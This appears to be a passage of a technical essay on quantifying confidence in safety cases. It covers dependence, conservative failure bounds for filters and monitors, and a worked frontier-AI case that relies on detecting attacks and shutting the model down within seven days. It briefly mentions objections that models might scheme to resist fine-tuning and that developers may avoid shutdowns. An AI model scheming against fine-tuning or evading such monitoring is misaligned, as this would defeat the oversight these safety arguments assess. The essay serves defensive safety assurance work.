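The chain rule is exact under any dependence because it restates the definition of conditional probability. The hard part is supplying the conditional confidences it needs. An assessor who enters unconditional ones is assuming independence, and gets 0.612 for the common example instead of 0.761. Sometimes the wording of the sub-claims prevents this mistake, as in an incident procedure where the claim about each stage is already conditional on the previous stage having worked.

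The separate confidences can be used to check the conditional ones. With the values 0.89 and 0.95, A and B are both true with probability 0.801, and all three claims are true with probability 0.761. Since C has confidence 0.80 overall, the probability that C is true while A or B is false is only 0.039. This implies that if A or B is false, C has a probability of about 20%. An assessor who finds that too low should reduce the 0.95.

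People who forecast AI risk have argued over a similar calculation, in which a forecaster divides a catastrophe into successive steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Critics call this the "multiple stage fallacy" and say it gives answers that are systematically too low. They argue that the product covers only one route to the catastrophe, and that people adjust too little when they imagine the earlier steps happening. If three steps that a forecaster thought unlikely have all happened, the forecaster's view of the world was probably wrong, and the fourth step deserves a much higher probability than it first seemed to. Defenders reply that the method is mathematically sound, that skilled forecasters rely on it, and that nobody has produced good evidence of a systematic error.

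Both sides can be right, because the rule is exact but the judgements used in it may be inaccurate. Small errors accumulate quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. If six steps each have a conditional probability of 0.9, the result is 0.53, but a forecaster who judged each at 0.8 would get 0.26.

This problem affects safety cases less when confidence in their sub-claims is high. If sub-claim A has confidence 0.90 and sub-claim B has 0.85, the probability of B given A must lie between 0.83 and 0.94, so an assessor who stays within that range can't misjudge it by much. If both sub-claims have confidence 0.3, the conditional probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

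In a safety case, the product of the probabilities is the confidence that the system is safe. Setting conditional probabilities too low, or ignoring other ways the main claim could be true, therefore makes the assessor too cautious. In a model of steps towards harm, the same two mistakes make the assessor underestimate the danger.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability cannot distinguish ignorance from conflicting evidence. An assessor might give a claim 0.5 because nobody has tested it, or because half the tests support it and half count against it. Dempster–Shafer theory represents the two cases differently. For a true-or-false claim, the assessor divides a total of one among belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. Written as (b, d, u), the untested claim gets (0, 0, 1) and the disputed one gets (0.5, 0.5, 0).

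Dempster's rule combines two sources of evidence about the same claim:

belief = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − b₁d₂ − d₁b₂)

The numerator covers the cases where both sources support the claim, or where one supports it and the other is uncertain. Dividing by the denominator rescales the result to exclude cases where the sources contradict each other. Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues used this rule for safety arguments. In their example, a fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it, supports a claim with (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and tests support it with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The numerator is 0.66 and the denominator is 0.81, so the combined belief is 0.815, higher than either source gives alone.

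Belief rises because the rule treats the sources as independent. If neither source contains any disbelief, the combined belief is 1 − u₁u₂, which is the product rule for redundancy with uncertainty in place of doubt. Three sources with belief 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 again give 0.997. The extra numbers describe each source more fully, but they don't represent a fault the sources share. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledged that safety arguments often violate the independence assumption and left the problem for later work.

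Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such theories may suit the assessment of evidence, though they note that researchers have questioned Dempster's rule and proposed many replacements without settling on one. They consider the theories unsuitable for the steps above the evidence, because assessors then have to use one calculation to judge whether the argument is sound, deal with objections to it and measure its strength.

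### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, uses the same three quantities and can derive them from counts. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply this to a vision model that detected 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. The opinion is (0.956, 0.043, 0.001). A model that detected 22 cones and missed one would have nearly the same hit rate, but its opinion would be (0.88, 0.04, 0.08). Even a large count does not measure whether the test images resemble real roads, so the researchers add uncertainty by hand.

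To turn an opinion into one probability, the assessor also needs a base rate, which determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour. The usual value is 0.5. If all the doubt in the common example is uncertainty, a base rate of 0.5 raises the three probabilities to 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, and their product to 0.79. With a base rate of zero, the product is 0.612. A cautious assessor therefore has to justify the base rate as well as the evidence.

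In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) match an operation to each type of argument step, much as Bloomfield and Rushby do. They use a form of multiplication for conjunctions and its "or" counterpart for alternative safeguards. They use "fusion" to combine several bodies of evidence for the same claim. A further operation carries an opinion from premise to conclusion, using two opinions about the conclusion, one assuming the premise is true and the other assuming it is false.

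Their example has three pieces of evidence with belief 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the result for the main claim is (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). When they set belief in all the evidence to 1, belief in the main claim rose only to 0.86. The remaining 0.14 was uncertainty from the links between the steps, since each link had belief 0.95. Showing this loss is an advantage over methods that assume every inference holds.

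The independence assumption is less visible. One step in the example relies on either of two safeguards, with beliefs of 0.76 and 0.57. The "or" operation gives 1 − 0.24 × 0.43 = 0.90, and the link reduces this to 0.85. If the two beliefs rested on the same evidence, the assessor could justify only 0.76 before applying the link and 0.72 after.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues define opinions as independent when their sources of evidence do not overlap. They acknowledge that real arguments often break this condition, for instance when several metrics come from one dataset or AI model. For evidence about a single claim, they propose averaging the opinions instead of accumulating them. Suppose 100 tests produce 98 successes, and two reports on those tests are counted as separate evidence. Accumulating the reports counts the 100 tests as 200 and halves the uncertainty from 2% to 1%, while averaging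 leaves it at 2%. The researchers offer no similar remedy for conjunctions or alternative safeguards, and they name a systematic treatment of shared evidence as an important next step.

Similar double counting can occur after release. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues update confidence in the cone detector while it runs in a driving simulator. They divide the video into windows of ten frames and count a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence rises gradually over windows without violations and drops immediately after a violation. The calculation assumes that the windows are independent, but successive windows may show the same cones in the same light. A hundred clean windows would count as 1,000 separate successes, even if the vehicle had barely moved. Herd and colleagues plan to model this correlation in future work. Until then, the immediate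 penalty is a sensible precaution, but the gains between violations could be too large.

### Twelve methods under test

Graydon and Holloway (2016) ran the most thorough test of such calculations in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They examined twelve published methods, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they first tried to reproduce the inventors' example. They then altered the example, for instance by adding hazards or weakening one piece of evidence, and looked for results that no sensible assessor would accept. They kept the inventors' formulas and weights as far as possible, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse. They found counterexamples for nine methods. The other three had no worked example that they could reproduce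 and usefully alter.

They also looked for evidence that the methods work and found only two empirical studies. In one, 31 students assessed small arguments, and their answers differed from the method's by roughly one category on a verbal scale, about as much as they differed from their own repeated answers. But the researchers had used the same answers to set the method's parameters, which partly explains the agreement. The other study measured opinion rather than accuracy. It asked 21 safety experts whether a method would make assessments more accurate, and thirteen agreed while eight were neutral.

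Graydon and Holloway give a counterexample to the method of Ayoub and colleagues. They extended the method's original example to 21 hazards, each with a belief of about 0.8 that it was under control, and the method gave 0.801 for the main claim. They then supposed that someone had entered the wrong premises into the proof for one hazard, which cut belief in that hazard's control to 0.05. The main claim fell only to 0.765, because the method averages over hazards and the other twenty stayed at about 0.8.

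They then merged nineteen of the hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that belief fell to 0.079, so the method would reject an argument it had just accepted. That figure seems to be a mistake, because three hazards remained after the merger but 0.079 is their total belief divided by 21. Dividing by three gives a belief of 0.555 and an uncertainty of 0.075 instead of the reported 0.868. Ayoub and colleagues reject arguments in which uncertainty is high relative to belief, so the reason for rejection disappears. The underlying objection still holds, because merging the hazards still lowered belief from 0.765 to 0.555.

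Graydon and Holloway based another counterexample on a Bayesian network by Xingyu Zhao and colleagues. The network takes 90% confidence that two known hazards are gone and 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, and calculates confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the 85% figure. The last column of the table shows the result if the assessor instead multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby do.

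| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Network's confidence in safety | Multiplying by the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% | 0.09% |

Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The network outputs 86% because its probability table assigns a probability of at least 80% to the premises being adequate, even when the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues themselves called the table "very arbitrary".

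### Which replies succeed

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new rules pass all these tests. They are right about the hazard list, because multiplying by the side-claim is enough to make confidence in safety respond strongly to completeness, without the earlier check for soundness. They misquote the lowest setting as 0.01%, which makes their result 0.009%, but this error does not affect the conclusion.

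Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about one weak sub-claim among many is only partly successful. They admit that most of their rules are not very sensitive to it, and they rely on the logical check to catch it. An assessor would certainly refuse to accept a sub-claim with confidence 0.05. But suppose nineteen hazards have confidence 0.99 and one has 0.60. The average is 0.97, while confidence that all twenty are under control is at most 0.60. The logical check may not catch this, because Bloomfield and Rushby don't set a threshold for how confident an assessor must be to accept a sub-claim as true. They do recommend the product rule and the sum of doubts as supplementary indicators of weak sub-claims, and here the sum of doubts would reveal the problem by giving a confidence of 0.41.

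Graydon and Holloway also object that averages depend on how finely the assessor divides the argument. Two sub-claims with confidences of 0.95 and 0.50 average 0.725. If the assessor splits the first into ten smaller ones, each still at 0.95, the average rises to 0.909. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They say that arguments divide naturally into parts, and that a tenth of a test campaign would give less confidence than the whole. They are right about dividing evidence, but splitting a claim tends to raise the confidences. If a claim that ten hazards are all under control has probability 0.95, the probability that any given one is under control is at least 0.95.

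Their own formula allows a better answer. If the first sub-claim has half the weight, its ten parts should have a twentieth each, which keeps the average at 0.725. Using weights based on risk rather than equal weights therefore meets the objection. Graydon and Holloway noticed that equal weights might be the cause of the problem, but every inventor who had given weights for an argument over hazards had made them equal.

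Multiplying beliefs can reasonably give low confidence in safety even when an assessor is confident about each hazard. In a method by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski that multiplies belief, an assessor was certain that four of twenty hazards were under control, had "very high confidence" about thirteen and "high confidence" about three. The method gave "very low confidence" in safety. Graydon and Holloway find this implausible, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite such results as their reason for giving up the product as a general rule. But if "very high confidence" leaves even a 10% doubt about each of thirteen hazards, and those doubts are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the thirteen is out of control. The result is implausible only if the doubts largely coincide or the words stand for much smaller doubts. An assessor who thinks so should say which and why, instead of changing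 to a formula that hides the total doubt.

By contrast, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, calculated a lower limit. They count a conclusion as true only when all its premises are true, arguing that if it could still hold with a premise false, the argument had more premises than it needed. This rule means nobody has to estimate how likely the conclusion is when a premise is false, which is the estimate that went wrong in the network of Zhao and colleagues. Nešić and colleagues report that their method gives the expected results on the cases where earlier methods failed. The rule suits a conjunction but undervalues redundancy, where the second safeguard is there because the first may fail. To get credit for redundancy, an assessor has to write it into the claim itself, as "at least one of these safeguards works", and then find evidence for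 that claim.

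## When the sub-claims are about failure rates

Some sub-claims contain a probability of their own. An assessor might be 95% confident that an input filter fails on at most 1% of demands. A demand is any occasion when the filter has to act, such as an attempted attack. To estimate risk, the assessor needs the probability that the filter fails on the next demand, which depends on both the 1% limit and the 5% doubt that the limit holds.

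### The worst case for one safeguard

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out how high this probability can be. Suppose an assessor has doubt x in the claim that the failure rate is at most y, and knows nothing else about the rate. In the worst case, the rate is exactly y if the claim is true, and the safeguard always fails if the claim is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

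(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For the filter, this is 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005 = 0.0595, almost six times the claimed rate. The formula is symmetric in x and y, but the doubt is usually much larger than the claimed rate and so largely determines the result.

| Claimed failure rate | Doubt | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5.95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 0.001% | 5% | 5.0% |
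| 1% | 1% | 1.99% |

Reducing the doubt from 5% to 1% lowers the worst case by two thirds, while making the claim a thousand times stricter lowers the worst case by less than one percentage point.

Bishop and colleagues wanted to test an argument they had met during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the main protection system's software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Some people in the discussion seemed to assume that reasonable confidence in this figure would justify treating a weaker one, once in 1,000, as certain. Treating the weaker figure as certain requires 99.91% confidence in the stricter one, according to the formula.

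An assessor might want the probability that the filter stops 100 attacks in a row. Raising the worst case for one attack, 0.9405, to the power of 100 gives 0.2%, but this counts the doubt about the failure rate again for each attack, even though the rate is fixed. If the claim is true and the attacks are independent, the filter stops all 100 with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. The overall probability is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.366, or about 35%. Bishop and colleagues warn that each such question needs its own worst case.

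### Dependent failures and dependent doubts

Now suppose that harm occurs only if an input filter and an output monitor both fail on the same demand. The assessor is 95% confident that the filter fails on at most 1% of demands, and 95% confident of the same for the monitor. Dependence between the failures and dependence between the assessor's doubts, distinguished in the first section, both affect the probability of harm. The table shows the worst-case probability of harm.

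| | Failures independent, given the rates | Failures overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts independent** | 0.0035 | 0.0125 |
| **Doubts coincide** | 0.050 | 0.0595 |

If everything is independent, both the doubts about the claims and the failures themselves, the assessor can multiply the two worst-case failure probabilities, and 0.0595 × 0.0595 is about 0.0035. If the doubts coincide, the two claims are either both true or both false. With probability 0.95 both are true, and the safeguards, failing independently, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of demands. With probability 0.05 both are false, and in the worst case both safeguards always fail. The worst-case probability that both fail is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05, or about 0.050.

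If the monitor also misses exactly the attacks that the filter misses, the first term becomes 0.95 × 0.01 and the total is 0.0595. This is the Fréchet limit, so without an assumption about dependence, adding the monitor does not improve the guarantee.

Proving that the two safeguards fail independently would lower this bound only from 0.0595 to 0.050. Showing that the doubts are independent would lower it to 0.0125, even if the failures overlapped completely. A developer could work towards making the doubts independent by having different teams test the safeguards on separately collected attacks.

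The assessor can also make claims about how often both safeguards fail together. The claim that they do so on at most 1% of demands is true if either original claim is true, so the assessor can be at least 95% confident in it. The claim that they do so on at most 0.01% of demands needs both original claims and independent failures. If the failures are independent, the assessor can be at least 90% confident in it, by the sum of doubts. Whether a claim about the pair is a redundancy or a conjunction therefore depends on how strict the claim is.

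### Multiplying cautious figures

Engineers sometimes multiply deliberately pessimistic failure rates and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a protection system that was required to fail at most once in a million demands. The system had two separate channels, each of which could shut the plant down by itself. Its engineers multiplied cautious failure rates for the channels, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, to get 1 in a million.

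Littlewood and Povyakalo object that pessimism about each channel and optimism about joint failures are very different things. They suggest that the assessor state a confidence that the channels fail together no more often than independent channels would. This is easier to defend than exact independence, which is a single point on a continuous scale. If two safeguards are known to fail on 1% of demands each, and this confidence is 90%, the probability that both fail is at most

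0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about eleven times the product of the rates.

Tests of the whole system can then reduce the bound. For channels with failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, an assessor with 90% confidence would need 43,667 demands without a system failure to support a claim of 1 in 1,000,000, while an assessor with 99% confidence would need 1,055.

A similar adjustment can allow for dependence between doubts. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, show that multiplying is safe if the assessor first raises each average rate by one standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the assessor is about that rate. If two safeguards each have an average failure rate of 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the assessor would multiply 1% by 1% and get 0.01%, compared with 0.0025% if the doubts were independent.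 The adjustment still requires the failures to be independent once the rates are given, so it does not cover dependence between the failures themselves.

### Fallback claims

The worst case of 0.0595 assumes that the filter is useless if the claim about it is wrong. Assessors can often rule that out. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, weight the risk by confidence in the safety argument:

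risk ≤ p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

Here p_L is confidence that the argument is correct, q_L is the argument's claimed failure probability, and q_H is the highest failure probability possible if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for weighing the consequences of a wrong argument has the same form. Setting q_H to 1 gives x + y − xy.

If the assessor is certain that the filter fails on at most 10% of demands even if the 1% claim is wrong, the worst case falls from 0.0595 to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0145. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls the 10% bound a "backup" claim. Evidence for it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right to.

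Fallback claims matter most when the main claim is extreme. Strigini imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in ten million per flight, and that the other 10% have a risk of one in a hundred. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the wrongly certified 10%, so a stricter standard for the other 90% would make almost no difference.

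Fallback claims also change which kind of dependence matters more. The next table repeats the calculation for the filter and monitor, taking it as certain that each failure rate is at most 10%.

| | Failures independent, given the rates | Failures overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts independent** | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| **Doubts coincide** | 0.0006 | 0.0145 |

With the fallbacks, showing that the failures are independent lowers the bound from 0.0145 to 0.0006, while showing that the doubts are independent lowers it only to 0.0102. Without the fallbacks, showing that the doubts are independent lowered the bound more. A developer should therefore establish how badly each safeguard could perform before deciding which kind of dependence to investigate.

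Fallback claims are rarely certain, and the relevant confidence is the one the assessor would have after learning that the main claim was false. If that is 80%, and the filter might otherwise always fail, the worst case is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.0235

If both claims rest on the same test set, whatever makes the 1% claim false may well make the 10% claim false too. A fallback claim supported by different evidence, such as attacks by an outside team, adds more confidence.

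Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest finding realistic values for the formula by studying how often past safety claims in an industry were wrong, and how badly. Aviation has decades of such records, but AI safety cases are too new to provide them.

### Learning from operation without failures

A single success shows that a safeguard does not always fail. Bishop and colleagues used this fact in a method that researchers now call conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor's stated confidence is consistent with many possible initial beliefs, and the method uses the ones that give the highest failure probability after updating on n demands without a failure.

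The worst case still has only two possible failure rates. One is the claimed limit y, with probability 1 − x. The other is a higher rate z, with probability x. After n successes, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most the largest value, over all choices of z, of

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

A very high z would make failure likely, but it would also make n successes unlikely. The worst z balances these two effects and falls as n grows. For the filter, it is about 10% after 10 demands and 2% after 100.

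| Demands without a failure | Worst case, no fallback | Worst case, rate certainly at most 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.95% | 1.45% |
| 1 | 2.27% | 1.41% |
| 10 | 1.18% | 1.18% |
| 100 | 1.02% | 1.02% |

The fallback claim makes a large difference at first but none after about ten demands, because by then operating the system has provided the same information. Strigini describes the same pattern. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) concludes that even fallback arguments for modest levels of safety are useful in early operation.

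Progress is slower for stricter claims. With 80% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, it takes about 1,000 demands without an accident to bring the worst case down to 1 in 10,000. Until then, someone has to accept the higher risk, which is a reason to begin with a small release.

The bound for the filter never falls below 1%, however long the record, because the worst case puts the assessor's whole 95% confidence at exactly that rate. Bishop and colleagues avoid this limit when the assessor thinks the safeguard might have no faults at all. They give results for a claimed rate of 0.05%, held with 95% confidence, after 1,000 demands without a failure:

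| Initial probability of no faults | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052% |
| 10% | 0.043% |
| 50% | 0.019% |
| 90% | 0.003% |

The method requires that the observed demands represent future ones and that every failure is detected. Both conditions are doubtful for safeguards against deliberate misuse, because attackers change their methods after failing and a developer may never learn of an attack that succeeded.

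### A safeguard that may be perfect

Two imperfect safeguards tend to fail together because some demands are hard for both. If the first fails, the demand was probably difficult, so the second is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid this problem when one safeguard is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail dangerously on any demand.

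Suppose channel A is a complex monitor that fails on a fraction p_A of demands, and channel B is a short program with probability p_B of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system can then fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect, so

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand. Once p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the probability that A fails on a given demand. If A fails on 1% of demands and B has a 5% chance of being imperfect, the system fails with probability at most 0.0005. If instead both channels have known failure rates, the assessor cannot simply multiply them, because the result also depends on how far the channels' difficult demands overlap.

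The result leaves open the dependence between the assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B, neither of which is known exactly. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B too. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such dependence can come only from faults common to both channels. They set aside a probability C for those faults and assume that the system always fails if they are present:

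P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessor's own probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a plausible value for C, based on the limits that British assessors place on any claim. If P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100, the total is 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. The formula is valid only if C covers all the dependence, which an assessor has to judge without data.

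Littlewood and Povyakalo's 2013 paper drops that requirement, but the resulting bound can be much weaker. In one of its examples, an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100. If the doubts may coincide, the bound on system failure is about 0.05. If the assessor can add fallback claims, held with certainty, that p_A is at most 1 in 1,000 and p_B at most 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 5 in a million. The paper gives 10 in a million because of an arithmetic error.

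Perfection is also hard to support with tests, because a long run of successes fits a very small failure rate just as well. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor protection system that faces about 100 demands in 50 years, a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures. Tests can support a claim of quasi-perfection more easily, and the bound increases by at most the quasi-perfect failure rate.

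No one could plausibly claim that a large language model used as a monitor is perfect or nearly perfect. The claim is more plausible for a short program that blocks all outgoing network connections, if blocking them is enough to prevent the harm.

### Probability boxes

Risk models often have many uncertain inputs besides failure rates, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an incident. A probability box describes such an input when the assessor cannot justify an exact distribution. For every possible value, it gives lower and upper limits on the probability that the input is at or below that value.

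The claim about the filter is a simple probability box. The probability that its failure rate is at most 1% lies between 0.95 and 1. For any threshold below 1%, the probability that the failure rate is at or below it could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst distribution in this box has an average failure rate of 0.0595, as before. If a fallback limit of 10% is known with certainty, the box narrows because the probability is exactly 1 for every threshold of 10% or more.

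Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, gives a method for bounding a model's output when the dependence between such inputs is unknown:

1. Divide each input's probability scale into slices, for example twenty slices of 5%, and find the range of values that each slice allows. For the filter, the top slice allows any failure rate from 0 to 100%, and the other nineteen allow rates from 0 to 1%.
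2. For every combination of slices, find the lowest and highest output the model can produce.
3. Use a linear program to distribute probability over the combinations so that the output is as likely, or as unlikely, as possible to exceed a chosen threshold. Every slice must keep its 5%.

Iskandar applies the method to a decision about how many animals to test before importing a herd. Probability boxes describe the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak, while the test's two accuracy rates have exact distributions. If the accuracy rates are independent of the infection rate and cost, the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is between 0 and 0.475. The upper limit rises to 0.525 if the two groups may depend on each other in any way.

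Unknown dependence therefore widens the interval by five percentage points, but the interval was already wide because the inputs were so imprecise. Some of the increase may come from the calculation, which replaces exact values of the accuracy rates with ranges when it allows for unknown dependence. The results also contain some numerical error. The upper limit was 0.477 when the two accuracy rates were independent and 0.475 when any dependence between them was allowed, but allowing more possibilities cannot lower the maximum.

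The amount of computation grows quickly too. Twenty inputs with five slices each have about 10¹⁴ combinations, so larger models need approximations.

The method allows for dependence between uncertain inputs, but the model determines how failures combine. Multiplying the failure rates of the filter and monitor is correct only if their failures are independent once the rates are known. With a model that multiplies them, unknown dependence between the inputs gives a worst-case average of 0.050. The model would have to use the lower of the two failure rates instead of their product to give 0.0595, the figure that holds under any dependence.

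## A frontier AI safety case worked through

Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so Barrett and colleagues rely on a quick response to novel attacks in their cyber-misuse case. They claim that the developer will detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, and they argue separately that such an attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in that time. They apply both the sum of doubts and the product rule to the seven-day claim.

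### Seven judgements about seven days

The response has three stages, each with its own deadline.

| Stage | Sub-claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revision | The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Removal | The developer takes the system offline within one day of the main claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 |

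The side-claims concern the quality of the evidence. For removal, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency shutdown protocol, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. A seventh judgement, also 0.8, is for the condition that the three stages follow one another without delay.

All seven numbers are hypothetical. For real cases, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They lacked the access and time to engage human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points.

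On 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than the site's own forecasters. For example, events it gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time than events the forecasters gave a 70% chance. But good calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would be perfectly calibrated.

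Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight objections to the cyber case was to hold up. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the objections that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It put the eighth, that models might scheme to resist fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between four and seven percentage points.

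Such consistency makes the panel reproducible, which helps when outsiders have to check a number. But it is poor evidence of accuracy, because copies of one model share its blind spots. At the correlation Kohli measured between the errors of different models, 50 judges would provide about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and 50 copies of a single model would probably provide less. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI.

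### Carrying the numbers up

Multiplying all seven figures gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2 in one place. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a confidence of zero.

The sum-of-doubts rule holds under any dependence between the claims, so the paper is wrong to list independence as an assumption. The result is exact only when no two claims can be false together, so the paper is also wrong to describe it as exact when the claims are independent.

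The mistake matters here because the three stages may share a budget, a team and research findings, as Barrett and colleagues point out. A reader who thought both rules needed independence would discard both, although the sum of doubts is still valid without it.

Bloomfield and Rushby reinterpret the step as a chain of conditional probabilities. They multiply the two figures for each stage, which gives 0.48 for detection, 0.81 for revision and 0.56 for removal, and then multiply these three results to get 0.218. They consider this result exact because the sub-claims are already worded conditionally. For example, the five days for revision start at detection.

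The chain gives more than 0.17 only because Bloomfield and Rushby leave out the side-claim about delays between stages. Their own method multiplies by confidence in that side-claim, which brings the result back to 0.174.

The result is exact only if 0.81 is the confidence in a timely revision given that monitoring detected the attack within a day, and 0.56 is the confidence in a timely removal given that both earlier stages succeeded. Barrett and colleagues did not define their numbers this way. The wording of the removal claim does not quite fit either, because its one-day period starts when the main claim becomes false, which may be before the developer has finished revising the case.

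Conditional wording puts the stages in order, but it does not remove the unknowns they share. If one team does all three jobs, an assessor who learned that its monitoring worked would think better of the team and might raise the other two figures to 0.90 and 0.75. The chain would then give 0.324 before the side-claim is included, about 50% higher than 0.218.

If the three stage figures are separate confidences instead, the Fréchet interval for all three being true is 0 to 0.48. That interval still assumes independence within each stage, because each stage figure is a product. With no assumption about dependence, the interval from the original seven figures is 0 to 0.60.

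| Calculation | Confidence that every part holds |
|---|---|
| Seven parts, any dependence | 0 to 0.60 |
| Three stages, any dependence | 0 to 0.48 |
| Three stages as a chain, without the side-claim about delays | 0.218 |
| The same chain with that side-claim, or seven independent parts | 0.174 |

The widest interval gives only a rough idea of the confidence, but it is enough for a decision. If the developer needs 95% confidence, this argument falls short under any assumption about dependence.

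The seven-day claim could still be true, because a fast stage can make up for a slow one. If detection took three days, revision two and removal one, the system would be offline after six days even though detection had missed its deadline. The limit of 0.60 therefore applies to the argument as written. If revisions usually take two days, the developer could set deadlines of four days for detection, two for revision and one for removal. The total would still be seven days, and the developer could be much more confident of meeting a four-day detection deadline than a one-day deadline.

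### How much confidence each part needs

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence each part needs for the whole claim to reach a target. If all seven parts are held with equal confidence, each needs about 99.3% under either rule to give 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. The table extends the calculation to arguments with more parts and to a stricter target. Its last column gives the best case, in which the doubts are nested and the conjunction is as probable as any one of its parts.

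| Target | Parts | Needed in each part, sum of doubts | Needed in each part, product rule | Needed in each part, nested doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 | 99.29% | 99.27% | 95% |
| 95% | 20 | 99.75% | 99.74% | 95% |
| 95% | 50 | 99.90% | 99.90% | 95% |
| 99% | 7 | 99.86% | 99.86% | 99% |
| 99% | 20 | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99% |
| 99% | 50 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99% |

The requirement is so strict because every part has to be true. Caution about dependence adds very little, since the two rules never differ by more than about 0.02 percentage points.

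Strong positive dependence would lower the confidence required in each part. If four fifths of the doubt in each part came from a single shared cause that would make every part false, seven parts would need 97.7% each to meet the 95% target, and 20 parts would need 99.0%. To use these lower figures, the assessor has to name the shared cause and justify how much of the doubt it accounts for.

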